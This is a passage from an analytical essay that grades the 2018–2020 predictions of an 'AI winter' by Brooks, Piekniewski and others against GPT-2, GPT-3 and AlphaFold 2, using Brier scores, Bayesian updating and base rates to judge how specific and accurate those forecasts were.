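The usefulness verdict rests on one result, AlphaFold 2, which arrived a month before the cut-off. One result is enough to refute the claim that DeepMind's work applies *only* to games. There were already signs that deep learning could help science elsewhere. In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, the introduction to The Economist's special report of June 2020, Cross described a system that picked out 100 molecules as possible antibiotics, one of which proved to be a potent new drug. Other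 researchers built that system, so it doesn't test the claim about DeepMind.

Marcus gets opposite verdicts on two parts of the understanding claim because GPT-3 reasoned better than he had expected, but still unreliably.

### Money and mood

Scoring the funding claim would require yearly figures for investment and jobs through 2020, but the sources that discussed a winter at the time offer only partial evidence. In December 2019, Bayesian Investor noted that venture capital for AI had grown for two years and then stabilised, with little of the excitement the author would expect in a bubble. Level funding is ambiguous because it can come before a fall or another rise. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI also confused the author, as it fitted no familiar pattern. *AI Winter Sets In* added that AI was bringing in significant revenue.

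These fragments count against a collapse in funding before 2020, but they have little to do with the three results. Microsoft funded OpenAI before GPT-3 existed. If investors spent more because of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, most of that spending came after the cut-off.

The sceptics did better on sentiment, though a claim that it fell is partly right about companies and mostly wrong about the popular press. Cross reported that confidence was wavering, that managers were finding AI hard to put into practice, and that an analyst at the research firm Gartner thought 2020 might be the year when enthusiasm turned down. In a discussion of the BBC's article that January on Slashdot (2020), one reader expected an "AI Autumn" and no hard crash, because so many people were already using the technology. That forecast is a fair description of the evidence from business. In the popular press, however, hype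 was still the main theme of AI stories, as Brooks complained in January 2021.

### How Brooks graded himself

Brooks colours each date in his tables once he can judge it. Green means he was accurate, red means he was too pessimistic, and blue means he was too optimistic. He reserved a paler blue for events that he correctly said would not happen before a certain year, but that still had not happened years later. This deals with a weakness of "no earlier than" predictions, which count as correct even if the event never happens.

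| Entry | Date | Brooks's grade | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Correct | The year was over when he published. |
| The technical press reports on those limits | BY 2018 | Correct | A few articles were enough. |
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct | His main example says that AI was oversold. |
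| Venture investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Nobody can tell when they learned this. |
| The press and researchers move past the Turing test | NET 2022 | Correct | The evidence is mostly a lack of coverage. |
| A "next big thing" emerges beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct | Large language models are deep learning. |
| A conversational agent has long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Half met in 2024, too optimistic in 2026 | His standard rose. |

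GPT-3 could have contradicted one of these predictions, because Brooks expected a laboratory version of his conversational agent no earlier than 2023 and GPT-3 arrived in 2020. It did not meet his description, since it could take in little text at a time and repeated itself in longer texts. None of his other predictions was about predicting text or protein structures, so the three results didn't contradict his list, but they barely tested it.

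#### The era of deep learning

In January 2020, Brooks thought the popular press had not quite reached the point of declaring deep learning over. Outsiders were saying so in opinion pieces, but reporters weren't yet, though he thought Axios and Wired were getting close. A year later he wrote "So we are there", because some outlets had accepted that deep learning had been oversold, and he gave Cross's article as an example.

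Cross did write that many of the grandest claims about AI had failed, and that the technology was a powerful pattern recogniser that lacked common sense. But he also wrote that billions of people used it every day and that a full-blown winter was unlikely. The Economist's *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), from the same special report, repeats in its headline that another winter is unlikely. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) drew on the same articles, and its title gives the opposite impression from Brooks's grade.

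An oversold product isn't necessarily finished, so the article doesn't meet the wording of the entry. MIT Technology Review's January 2019 analysis, which suggested that the era of deep learning was ending, is much closer to what he predicted, though it's debatable whether a technology magazine counts as popular press. The grade may therefore be right, but the evidence he gave for it is weak.

Even a clear success on this claim would only show what journalists believed. Cross's article came out two weeks after the GPT-3 paper and doesn't mention it. Cross calls language systems' understanding shallow and concludes that this "will limit how useful they can become".

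#### What investors had learned

Brooks predicted that venture investors would take until at least 2021 to realise that adding deep learning to an existing idea was not enough to make money. In January 2021 he wrote that many already had. He called the prediction "hot headed" and attributed it to his frustration with investors. This was the first time he admitted he had been too pessimistic.

He deserves credit for the admission, but he gave as little evidence for it as a lenient scorer would give for a success. He named no investors or deals, and his 2018 comment had conceded that nobody would know exactly when the change came. The Economist's article offers a little support. It says investors were starting to notice companies that had jumped on the AI bandwagon, and cites a survey by the fund MMC in which 40% of European AI start-ups did not seem to use any AI. But it is easier to spot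 a company that uses no AI than to judge whether one that does use it will make money.

Brooks's later complaints also conflict with the grade. In January 2025, he wrote that hype distorts where venture money goes, "always to something that promises impossibly large payoffs". If that is true, investors had either forgotten the lesson or never learned it, and his original pessimism was closer to the truth. The entry can't be scored either way, so it should count neither as the mistake he admitted nor as a success.

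#### The next big thing

In January 2018, Brooks predicted that somebody was already working on the next large advance in AI, though he did not know what it was. He reasoned that researchers usually publish the central idea behind such an advance years before the public notices it. In 2024 he counted large language models as a success for this prediction, but a year earlier, a month after the release of ChatGPT, he had guessed that the advance would be neuro-symbolic AI.

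Large language models are themselves deep learning, so whether they fulfil the prediction depends on what "beyond deep learning" means. If it means a different technique, nothing had qualified by December 2026, and the prediction has another year to run. If it means the next thing to excite people after the deep learning boom of the 2010s, he was right. The second reading fits his 2018 reply to LeCun better, since he wrote there about a new "poster child" for AI and said that deep learning itself would last.

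Whether Brooks got the date right also depends on a definition. He acknowledged that language models were already in the public mind in December 2022, just before his window opened. He counts 2023 because that was when people generally agreed on their importance, and his original wording did include "generally agreed upon". But a comment beside the entry in his original list said that many candidates would claim the title before 2023 and that "none of them will pan out". That comment was wrong, because enthusiasts were making large claims for GPT-3 in 2020, and the same line of models led to ChatGPT, which made his main prediction right.

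Since 2025 he has marked some results as "hemming and hawing", meaning that something looks like what he predicted but is not what people had promised. He uses the label mainly for driverless taxis that depend on remote staff. By the same logic, he could have used it for his prediction of a next big thing "beyond deep learning", since the next big thing turned out to be deep learning.

#### The conversational agent

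Brooks expected this kind of conversational agent to spread quickly after the first laboratory demonstration, because people already had smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo at home. In January 2024 he counted half of the forecast as done. Users could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no updatable memory beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 Brooks marked himself "too optimistic", and wrote that such an agent would need something like a memory of past episodes and probably a model that keeps updating.

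This time he scored himself harshly. The entry gives "2025" for deployed systems, without NET or BY. He treated that as a deadline, although a late arrival would not count against him if the date meant "no earlier than". He also raised his standard. The 2018 wording requires long-term context and no obvious repetition, but by 2026 he was looking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". By then, OpenAI had given ChatGPT a feature that carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. A lenient scorer could accept that as long-term context and judge that the deployed system arrived about on time.

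#### Grading before the date

In July 2026, Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived, leaving none dated before 2030 ungraded. Two of the seven said that robots that help the elderly and robots that carry parcels to the door would not arrive before 2028. He marked both correct because eight and a half of the ten years had passed with no visible progress. He is very probably right, but a strict scorer would wait the remaining 18 months because there is still a small chance that either prediction will prove wrong.

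Brooks's predictions about cars can be compared directly with other people's, because he kept a list of 21 forecasts that car makers and technology companies had made in 2017 or earlier. By January 2021, the dates for twelve had passed, and none of those had come true. He had no such list for language models, so it is harder to tell how much skill his AI predictions required.

### Turning words into a Brier score

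The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Piekniewski gave no probability, but he was "fairly positive" that a winter was coming. Suppose, for illustration, that this meant an 80% chance of a winter by the end of 2020. No winter had come by then, so the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Always answering 50% would score better, at 0.25. But if he meant 80% by 2030, nobody can score the forecast yet.

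| Illustrative reading of "fairly positive" | Score |
|---|---|
| 95% by the end of 2020 | 0.90 |
| 80% by the end of 2020 | 0.64 |
| 60% by the end of 2020 | 0.36 |
| 30% by the end of 2020, 80% eventually | 0.09 |
| 80% by 2030 | None yet |

The fourth reading may be the closest to his post, because he was more confident that a winter would come than that it would come soon. On that reading, he scores better than someone who always says 50%. The scores across the readings range from good to very bad entirely because of the probabilities the scorer made up.

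A single score is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time is well calibrated, but still scores 0.64 on the one forecast in five that fails. The other four score 0.04 each, for an average of 0.16. A fair assessment requires many forecasts, and Piekniewski made only one about the winter.

*Another AI Winter?* did give probabilities for the five years to the end of 2024: 10% for a clear decline, 40% for clearly no decline and 50% for an ambiguous outcome. Its score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. AI clearly did not decline, so the forecast scores 0.1² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.5² = 0.62. That is slightly better than the 0.67 for giving each outcome a third, mainly because the forecast put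 only 10% on a clear decline. A judge who called the outcome ambiguous would give it 0.42.

### How far one result should move a sceptic

A result can also weaken a belief without refuting it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the belief is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose that early in 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, a sceptic put the odds that deep learning was stalling at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a result as good as GPT-3 was four times as likely without a stall as with one, the odds should have fallen to 4 × ¼ = 1, a probability of 50%, leaving the sceptic undecided.

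Both inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the probability of a stall that remains after the result:

| Probability of a stall beforehand | Result equally likely either way | Twice as likely without a stall | 4 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 31% |

Hardly anyone disputed GPT-3's test scores, and much of the argument was about which column to use. Brooks thought there was "really nothing there", and someone who believes that will see GPT-3 as about equally likely whether or not the field is stalling, so it won't change their mind. Piekniewski's scaling claim comes close to ruling out a result like GPT-3, so a ratio of 20 seems reasonable for it. For the funding claim, the ratio from a test score alone is close to 1. Because the same result can greatly weaken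 one claim and barely affect another, "a stall" is too broad a belief to update.

Further results multiply the odds again only if each brings independent evidence. If AlphaFold 2 was also four times as likely without a stall, the sceptic who began at 4 to 1 would end at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of a stall. Counting AlphaFold 2 as independent is fairly reasonable, since a different laboratory produced it for a different problem, but counting GPT-2 and GPT-3 separately would be a mistake, because the same company built them by the same method. Setbacks count too, so if the delays to driverless cars were twice as likely with a stall as without one, they would raise the sceptic's probability of a stall from 20% to 33%.

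Someone who chooses a ratio after the fact can easily pick one that gives the answer they wanted. If a sceptic had written down in 2019 how surprising a network like GPT-3 would be, they could not have called it unimpressive a year later without admitting they had changed their mind.

### Invented dates and shared blame

Piekniewski never made the forecast that scores 0.64 in the illustration. The easiest mistake in scoring is to supply a date the author never gave, because a score can't be calculated without one. IFLScience did this with Brooks's winter warning of 2024. Sympathetic readers also assume a date, but one so distant that the forecast is never wrong. If the author gave no date, the forecast can't be scored.

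Another mistake is to let the failure of one claim count against all the others. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five unrelated claims should expect to get at least one wrong about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The claims in the winter debate, however, were related, because the forecasters expected technical disappointment to frighten investors. GPT-3 therefore weakened their reason for expecting funding to fall. It didn't show that funding would hold up, because investors can also leave during a recession or when a technology works but makes no money.

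The same caution applies to forecasts that came true. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that they would eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, and there were none. Brooks recorded this success in his post of 1 January 2021, and in the same post he wrote that GPT-3 would never be part of a serious product.

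## What the dates show about how specific the forecasts were

Brooks could check the robotaxi forecast at the end of 2020 by counting cars, because it gave a number and a deadline. His remark about GPT-3 gave neither, and most of the winter forecasts were similarly vague. Comparing them with the dates of GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 shows how few specific predictions they made.

### Who wrote before each result

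GPT-2 came out less than nine months after Piekniewski's post of May 2018, GPT-3 two years after, and AlphaFold 2 thirty months after. These gaps would be better evidence about his forecast if he had given a schedule. He named only one short period, in his October update, when he expected the next six months to be "particularly interesting". GPT-2 arrived about halfway through that period, but the prediction was too vague for any outcome to prove it wrong.

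The table gives the gap between each text and each result, mostly to the nearest month.

| Text | Date | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's list | 1 January 2018 | 13 months before | 29 months before | 35 months before |
| Piekniewski's post | 28 May 2018 | 9 months before | 24 months before | 30 months before |
| MIT Technology Review's analysis | 25 January 2019 | 20 days before | 16 months before | 22 months before |
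| BBC article | January 2020 | 11 months after | 4½ months before | 11 months before |
| The Economist's report | 11 June 2020 | 16 months after | 14 days after | 6 months before |
| Piekniewski's review of the year | 30 December 2020 | 23 months after | 7 months after | 30 days after |
| Brooks's scorecard | 1 January 2021 | 23 months after | 7 months after | 32 days after |

The first three texts were published before all three results, so the results could have proved them wrong. MIT Technology Review had the unluckiest timing. It called deep learning "just a small blip" in the long effort to reproduce human intelligence less than three weeks before GPT-2 came out. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that GPT-2 was coming, so this one case of bad timing is weak evidence of bad judgement.

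Anyone who wrote after a result had to account for it. The GPT-3 paper was two weeks old when Cross wrote in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (2020) that shallow understanding would limit language systems. His statement was still a forecast about their future usefulness, but it was already slightly out of date as a description of what they could do. Piekniewski and Brooks had seven months to consider GPT-3 before their reviews, so they were judging a published result.

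### What each forecast ruled out

A forecast is informative only if it rules something out. The AI winter Piekniewski forecast could come in 2019 or 2060, with any number of impressive results before it. His forecast couldn't fail, so he would deserve little credit if a winter eventually came.

In fact, history alone makes a winter at some point quite likely. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* dates the two earlier ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. AI as a field began in 1956, so by 2018 a winter had started about once every 31 years. If winters start at random at that rate, the chance of at least one starting within *t* years is:

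1 − e^(−t/31)

This gives a 9% chance of a winter within three years, 28% within ten and 80% within fifty. Two winters are too few for a reliable rate, and if Haigh is right that the first was not a winter, the rate is half as high. Still, a forecaster could say that a winter is very likely within fifty years without knowing anything about deep learning. A forecast of a 60% chance within three years would be a much stronger claim, and would need good evidence that deep learning was in trouble.

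According to Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020), the robotics professor Noel Sharkey told the BBC that he liked the term "AI autumn". Cross wrote of "an autumnal breeze". Almost any year with some disappointments would qualify as an autumn, whereas a winter requires funding and interest to fall.

Enthusiasts also made claims that could not be scored. Cross quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as calling developments in AI "more profound than fire or electricity", a claim that nothing by 2020 could have contradicted. The consultancy PwC predicted that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That forecast has a number and a date, but scoring it would require an estimate of how large the economy would have been without AI.

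Piekniewski was sometimes more specific about details than about the winter itself. In *AI winter addendum* (2018), a reply to his critics nine days after the first post, he wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car, and each AI start-up that quietly closed, would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Ten such events would leave fewer than one investor in a thousand. He was surely exaggerating, since AI start-ups close all the time, but this is one of the few times he put a number on the loss of investment.

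In the same reply, Piekniewski expected Google's self-driving project, then about ten years old, to last another ten unless one of its cars killed somebody. The ten years end in 2028, and the forecast looks right so far. The project is now Waymo, which according to Brooks served five major American cities in 2025. Piekniewski could therefore make a specific forecast while remaining sceptical. He doubted the technology but expected the project to survive because Google could afford the losses.

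### The case for leaving out the date

Piekniewski's defence is that crashes come suddenly. In a stock market bubble, he wrote, people talk the price up because they need buyers, then all try to sell at once, rather than slowly admitting that they paid too much and leaving the market. Hype would therefore stay high until shortly before the collapse, and nobody could tell when that would be.

This view of bubbles is reasonable, and a similar one may hold for breakthroughs. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that experts can estimate how long an engineering problem will take because they know which pieces they need, whereas nobody knows how to reach the answer to a scientific problem, so it could take a year or a century. If it is that hard to predict when discoveries will come, it may be as hard to predict when people will lose faith in them.

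A forecaster who can't name the date can still give a probability for a period. Seismologists can't tell when an earthquake will strike, so they publish the chance of a large one within the next few decades. Piekniewski could likewise have given the chance of an AI winter within a set number of years.

Piekniewski wrote that the rush for conference tickets in 2018 "does not contradict anything". Empty conferences would presumably have supported his forecast, so on this defence attendance figures could count for it but not against it.

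However, if hype is a lagging indicator, some other indicator has to fall first. Piekniewski wrote that seed financing, the first money a start-up raises, would dry up long before anyone recognised a winter, so several years of growing seed investment would have been evidence against his forecast. Clear technical progress would also have been evidence against it, because he expected a crash on the grounds that the technology could not meet investors' expectations.

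GPT-3 is evidence of this second kind, because test scores measure what a system can do, regardless of what people say about it. A lag explains why conferences were still full in 2018, but not why a much larger network did so much better in 2020. To keep his forecast unchanged, Piekniewski needed to argue either that GPT-3 was not real progress, as Brooks did, or that it was irrelevant to what investors had paid for. The second argument would have been fairly strong in 2020, because he thought most of the investors' hopes rested on self-driving cars.

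He could also have said how long the lag might be. If he had said three years at most, readers could have counted from May 2018. Because he set no limit, he could extend the deadline whenever he needed to, and by 2021 he was doing so.

Brooks faced a similar problem with Bitcoin and made no forecast. The day before he published his list, the price had passed $14,000, which he thought was insane. He almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but left that out because he had no expertise in pricing Bitcoin and because a market that made no sense to him then might not make sense later either. Like Piekniewski, he thought he saw a bubble that he could not time. Making no forecast meant he could get no credit for a later crash, but he also avoided a forecast that nobody could check.

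### Two forecasts that were wrong in useful ways

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a user of the forum LessWrong wrote some guesses about its successor. He graded them himself after the GPT-3 paper came out.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | What happened | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 | True |
| Will OpenAI publicise it? | Not publicly known until 2021 | OpenAI published the paper in 2020 | False |
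| What will it learn from? | 400 gigabytes of text, plus pictures | 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, plus smaller collections, but no pictures | True for text, false for pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, and turn text into pictures and pictures into text, at 70% of human performance | It worked only with text | False for pictures |
| How large will it be? | 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 175 billion | True |
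| How much compute will it need? | No idea | About 3 × 10²³ operations | None |

The guess about size was bold, because even its lower end was 67 times the size of GPT-2, and the largest language model anyone trained in the meantime had 17 billion parameters. His grading was a little generous, because his estimate of the amount of text was about 30% too low and he never said how to measure "70% of human performance". But readers can see both problems because he gave numbers.

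The user's mistake about pictures was the most useful one. Another forum member replied that the user had been too specific about how OpenAI would organise its work. According to press reports, OpenAI was developing a separate system that would learn from both images and text, so the guess might have been right about the company's direction but wrong about which model would be called GPT-3. The forum member advised splitting such predictions and forecasting outcomes that could come about in several ways, such as any model with more than 100 billion parameters. Someone who predicted only that language models would become more impressive would have been right but would have learned nothing from it.

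AlQuraishi's mistake about proteins was even more informative. After CASP13, he wrote that methods would get overall shapes right in about four years. He also thought, but did not write down, that scores above 90 for most targets were about ten years away, and AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years.

AlQuraishi had also expected a median backbone error of about 4 Å by 2022. AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 Å in 2020, but he thought the next-best group's results showed that his estimate would otherwise have been about right. The surprise was therefore that one laboratory had jumped far ahead of a field that was improving roughly as he had expected. He also recalled that he might have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physical forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 did not need that simulation, so he had misjudged the method as well as the date.

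After CASP14, some people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as proof that he had predicted the result. He answered that he "most certainly had not". Because he had published numbers, neither he nor his admirers could reinterpret the forecast to match the result.

Neither example shows that specific forecasts are more often right. Both men chose to review their own guesses in public, which few forecasters do, and AlQuraishi reported part of his forecast from memory.

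### A fairer list of results

GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are famous because they succeeded. The sceptics will seem to have done badly if their forecasts are tested only against famous successes, just as they would seem to have done well if the only test were driverless cars. A fair test needs a rule for choosing results that ignores how they turned out.

One possible rule is to include every AI target that someone publicly described and dated before the outcome was known, if the date or the result fell between January 2018 and December 2020. The rule also includes every round of a regular contest held in those years. The table applies the rule to the targets discussed here and is far from complete.

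| Target | Origin | Outcome by the end of 2020 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully autonomous car on the road in 2018 | Musk, 2015 | Missed | Sceptics |
| A Tesla drives itself across the United States by summer 2018 | Musk, early 2018 | Missed | Sceptics |
| General Motors launches driverless cars in 2019 | General Motors | Missed | Sceptics |
| One million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Musk, April 2019 | None | Sceptics |
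| Twelve other industry dates for driverless cars, with some possible overlap | Brooks's list of 2017 forecasts | All missed | Sceptics |
| Software beats professional testers at all Atari games | Survey of AI experts, 2016 | Probably reached early | Enthusiasts |
| Protein structure prediction | CASP13 and CASP14 | Large gains in both rounds | Enthusiasts |
| GPT-3 appears in 2020 with at least 100 billion parameters | LessWrong user, March 2019 | Reached | Enthusiasts |
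| DeepMind's staff falls by 20% in a year | Robin Hanson's question, November 2019 | Did not happen | Enthusiasts |

The sceptics were right in every row of the table about cars and wrong in the others. That pattern fits slow progress in self-driving cars better than a general stall in AI, which should have shown up in the other rows too.

The Atari row depends on a judgement about whether the result of DeepMind's program Agent57 matched the survey question. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought that Agent57 had probably met the target when it beat a "human baseline" on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. But the survey had asked about professional game testers and software with no game-specific knowledge.

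The DeepMind row can be scored without such judgement. Hanson's topic became a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *By November 2nd, 2020, will 80% or fewer people be employed by DeepMind* (2019). DeepMind had 836 employees, so a fall to 668 or fewer would make the answer yes. The 174 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the answer was no. This is a limited test of the funding claim, because one company with a rich owner can keep its staff while the rest of the industry shrinks.

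Driverless cars came closest to success with Waymo's taxi service in Chandler, Arizona, which opened to the public in October 2020 with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to count it because remote staff still watched over the cars, and noted that Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of the year. Even if the service counts, it fell far short of what the industry had promised.

The rule has its own biases. A list of dated targets will contain many that were never realistic, because companies announce dates partly to attract customers and investors. It will also miss surprises such as GPT-2, which is absent from the table because nobody had set a date for anything like it.

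A better list would come from people with no commercial interest in the results, who wrote their questions before anyone knew the answers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Such a set can still be unbalanced if the question writers ask mostly about things they expect to improve, but they can't choose questions by their outcomes.

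The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, publishes grades for the forecasts it has made since 2018. Of the 59 graded so far, 53% came true, or 66% with partial credit. In 2020 it correctly forecast that attention-based networks would move from language to vision and achieve the best results there. Specific forecasts by people who follow AI closely therefore often fail, though the percentage means little unless we know how difficult each forecast was.

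### What people noticed in 2020

Few people noticed GPT-3 at first, so commentators could have missed it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen recalls that OpenAI released the paper with no blog post or media campaign, and that it seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". GPT-3 drew more attention after OpenAI let some members of the public try it.

This makes the two-week gap before The Economist's report less damning, since a magazine needs time to prepare a special report and Cross may well have finished his article before most specialists had read the paper. Piekniewski's omission seven months later is harder to excuse, because by then newspapers were writing about GPT-3 and Brooks was complaining about them.

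Enthusiasts were surprised as well. Branwen had expected GPT-2's successor to have about 100 billion parameters and had thought that the benefits of size were already starting to shrink, which would have made a much larger model hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice the size of Branwen's estimate and still improved at about the rate the scaling law predicted. If someone following the subject that closely got it wrong, the sceptics' mistake about scaling was not foolish.

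Yet some of the evidence was already available in May 2018. The chart that Piekniewski discussed that month included AlphaGo Zero, and by OpenAI's estimates GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute. He could see that a laboratory was willing to use that much compute on a board game, but nobody had yet shown how much a language model would gain from the same amount.

The sceptics' successes also look easier in hindsight than they were. In January 2021 Brooks wrote that some of his predictions now seemed like "of course", though people had thought them surprisingly pessimistic in 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times, car makers and ride-hailing companies were promising until 2017 that self-driving cars would arrive no later than 2022. Doubting those dates took some independence, and Brooks deserves more credit for it than the outcome now suggests.

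### A forecast from 2018, rewritten

Three weeks after Piekniewski's post, Anthony (2018), a Metaculus user, tried to quantify the idea of a winter by opening a question about where an "AI winter index" would stand at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632 and the result was −0.5, so their error could be measured exactly, at 0.132.

The forecast in Piekniewski's last paragraph could have been just as easy to check. A version with resolution criteria might read:

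> In at least one calendar year after 2017, worldwide private investment in AI companies, excluding acquisitions, will be at least 50% below its highest total in any earlier year. The figures will be the first that Stanford University's AI Index publishes for each year. If it stops publishing them, three people whom both sides accept will choose a replacement.

| Deadline | Illustrative probability | Chance from the rate of past winters alone |
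|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 30% | 8% |
| End of 2024 | 55% | 19% |
| End of 2030 | 80% | 33% |

The 50% threshold comes from Grunewald. Leaving out acquisitions avoids false peaks, and using the first published figures prevents later revisions from changing the result. The three deadlines would have let Piekniewski express more confidence in the winter than in its timing. The probabilities are invented, and he would have had to choose his own. The last column shows how far his doubts about deep learning would have had to raise the probabilities above what history already suggested.

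The rewritten forecast covers only investment. Investment in AI could collapse while its use grows, as investment in internet companies did after 2000 while more people went online. Piekniewski would have needed a separate forecast for his view that the technology had stalled, naming a test and a score he thought no larger network would reach.

No such fall in investment had happened by the end of 2020 or 2024, so the first two lines would have scored 0.09 and 0.30. The third is still open and would come true only if investors halved their spending before the end of 2030.
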